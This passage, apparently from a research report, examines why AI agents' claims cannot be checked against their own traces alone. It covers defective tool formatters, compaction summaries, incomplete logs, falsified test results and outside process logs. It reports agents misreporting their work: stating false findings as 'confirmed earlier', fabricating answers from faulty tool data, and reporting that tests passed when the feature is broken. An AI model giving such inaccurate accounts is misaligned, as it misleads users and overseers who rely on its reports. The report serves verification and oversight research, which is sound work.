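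Some of the fall from 100% to 8% may come from agents following an instruction, not just from the added facts. In one published case, the defective text allowed the agent to say that a term did not appear in the transcript ("You may tell the user the term does not appear"), and the corrected text instructed it not to say that. Jeffries also chose cases that the defects were known to affect, and the agents couldn't make further tool calls. The rates show how much harm a bad formatter can do, but they can't be used to estimate how common bad formatters are.

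Defective wording also misled verifiers. Jeffries wrote a false answer for each case and asked three models whether the tool output supported it. For the first three defects, they accepted the false answer in all 90 judgements with the defective wording and in none of the 90 with the corrected wording. In another test, two verifiers judged each of 46 false answers that agents had written.

| Question to the verifier | Accepted, tool output only | Accepted, with the missing facts added |
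|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

Asking the verifiers whether the answer was correct made a difference only when they also had the missing facts. A stronger verifier would probably have the same problem, because the defective text contains no sign of the error.

Suppose a tool wrongly reports that it searched a document's full text and found no match, and the agent tells the user that the word isn't there. If the trace holds only the tool's text, the agent isn't hallucinating by the trace-based definition, because that text supports the claim, but the user is still misled. By contrast, a claim that the archive contains exactly 20 documents goes beyond even the defective text, which gives only the number the search found.

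The choice of reference also affects published error rates. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that 6% to 26% of runs with a tool fault ended in "confident fabrication", which happened when agents accepted faulty data the first time they saw it. Its preferred measure compares answers with the truth, whereas a checker that compared them with the tool output would pass any answer that repeated a false value exactly. A low hallucination rate measured against tool output therefore doesn't guarantee that answers are true, and training the model to repeat tool output more faithfully wouldn't fix a bad formatter.

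Comparing the formatter with the code behind it can expose the defect. Jeffries wrote a short prompt that asks a coding agent to make this comparison. In OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, the agent found a tool that searched only a limited stretch of recent history but reported messages outside it as not found. The project has accepted a fix. In another system, Hermes, the agent found a search tool that cut long lines at 500 characters without marking the cut.

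### What agent software drops or rewrites

The software around the model can lose information after the formatter has done its work. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) classified 3,864 bugs that users had reported in three widely used tools, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In 66 cases the terminal output was missing, cut short or corrupted, and in 151 a status message didn't match what had happened. Bug reports can't show how often these faults occur per session.

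Long sessions add another risk because the agent software compacts the history when the context fills up, replacing older parts with something shorter, often a summary that the model writes. In *Wait...what was I doing?*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) restarted one coding session 35 times from just before compaction, with a newly written summary each time. The agent had already found a way to do what the user wanted but hadn't built it yet. In 26 of the summaries, the model stated flatly that the approach was impossible.

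Some agents then treated that verdict as their own finding, and one wrote that it had "confirmed earlier" that no suitable interface existed. This claim matches the shortened history in the agent's context but not the full session log, so a checker needs the full log. Only 13 of the 35 runs continued with the original plan, compared with all 15 runs that kept the full history. However, false verdicts in the summaries had no clear link to which runs continued with the plan, and the experiment covers only one session.

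Logs can also lack the detail needed to check a claim. Dhuri could confirm that Claude Code had run tests before making its claims in all 180 steps of his web-programming trial. He couldn't do the same for Gemini CLI because its output gave the number of calls to each tool but not the commands.

### Comparing the agent's record with an outside log

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 395 unaltered execution records from five agent programs with a second log, kept outside the agent software, to find out what the records left out. The second log stored all messages to and from the model, every process that started and every file that changed. The comparison found 33 records that could mislead a reader.

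SWE-agent, a research tool for fixing software, produced 31 of the 33 faulty records, about a third of its 90 records. The other four programs together produced two in 305. When a model sends SWE-agent several tool calls in one reply, the software rejects them all and requests a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Because the rejected calls never ran, these gaps mostly hide what the model tried to do and are less of a problem for checking which commands ran.

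A seal shows only that nobody changed a record after it was written, not that the record is true. Dai and colleagues made another program, aider, write false records in 28 runs, and the chain of hashes passed verification every time. Signed tool receipts have the same limit.

Comparing messages also fails if the model received false information. An experiment with a program called mini-SWE-agent altered the results of failing tests to show a pass and an exit code of zero before they reached either the model or the saved record. Both accounts then agreed, but both were wrong. The outside log, however, also held the exit code that the operating system had recorded for the test process. Checking against that code caught the false pass in all 11 runs where a test had failed and raised no alarm in 14 ordinary runs.

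This works because the exit code comes from the process itself, before any other layer can change it. A log that recorded each process's exit code separately would also have shown the failed pytest command behind `tail`. The sample is small, though, and the researchers designed the check for this particular kind of falsehood.

Outside logs can also be incomplete. *Agent-Warden* (2026) describes a system that tracks an agent's processes and files from inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. But *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) found that monitoring a large set of system calls produces very large logs and loses many entries, so a command missing from such a log may still have run.

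A narrower log adds less overhead. The outside log in *Hearsay* needed to hold only 1.08 times as much data as the agents' own records, although the researchers' storage method used 2.78 times as much. Logging the model's messages added about a millisecond per call.

### Cheap records and what they can't settle

Three records take little effort to keep and cover many of these faults.

| Record | What it can settle | What it can't settle |
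|---|---|---|
| Exit code of each process | Whether a command reported failure | Whether the command checked anything useful |
| File hashes before and after a step | Whether a file changed, and which version a test used | Whether the change is correct |
| Raw tool output, before formatting or shortening | What the tool returned | Whether the tool's data was true and complete |

The hashes help with a fault found in audits of real agents, where an agent credits a result to the wrong version of the software. Raw output helps with bad formatters only if it includes facts such as the search limit and the total number of matches. In Jeffries's archive, the search fetched 20 documents and never passed the total to the formatter, so even the raw result wouldn't have shown that there were 4,752 more.

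None of these records can show that a test checked the right thing. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a test that stored a program's exit code but never read it. The test checked only that everything the program printed was on a list of expected results. When the program crashed, it printed nothing, so the test passed, and an outside log would correctly record that pass.

Agents' own tests can also be sound but too narrow. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten coding agents on building software features in two to ten stages, without telling them whether earlier stages had worked. The agents passed 62.7% of first stages, but only 28.5% of the finished features worked as a whole. In about 95% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error, and its own tests rarely rechecked earlier stages. An agent can therefore truthfully report that its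 tests passed even when the feature is broken.

A partial remedy is to run the test on code known to be broken, which rules out a test that always passes. The benchmark's builders did this with their hidden tests for new behaviour, which had to fail before each code change and pass after it. An exit code and a file hash from each run are enough to record the result. But a test may fail on the old code for an unrelated reason, such as a missing file, and even a good test may cover only part of what the user asked for.
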